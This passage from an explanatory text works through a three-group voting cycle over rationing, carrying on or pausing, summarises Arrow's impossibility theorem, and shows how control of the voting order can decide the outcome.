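| B | Ration | Carry on | Pause |
| C | Carry on | Pause | Ration |

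Groups A and C prefer pausing to rationing, A and B prefer rationing to carrying on, and B and C prefer carrying on to pausing. Whichever option is chosen, two thirds of the people would vote to replace it with another, so there is no stable majority choice to carry out. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a method for ranking three or more options always gives a consistent ranking, follows any unanimous preference, and ranks each pair of options only by how people compare those two. That method must copy one person's ranking, whatever the others want.

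In practice, people get around this with rules about who proposes what and in which order, and the order can decide the result. If the three groups first vote between pausing and rationing, pausing wins, then loses to carrying on. If they first vote between rationing and carrying on, rationing wins, then loses to pausing. If they first vote between carrying on and pausing, carrying on wins, then loses to rationing. Someone who knew the preferences and controlled the order of votes could therefore get any of the three outcomes without misleading anyone. A perfect brain interface wouldn't help, because in this example everybody already knows what everybody else wants. It might make things worse, since the company that ran the vote would also know everybody's preferences.
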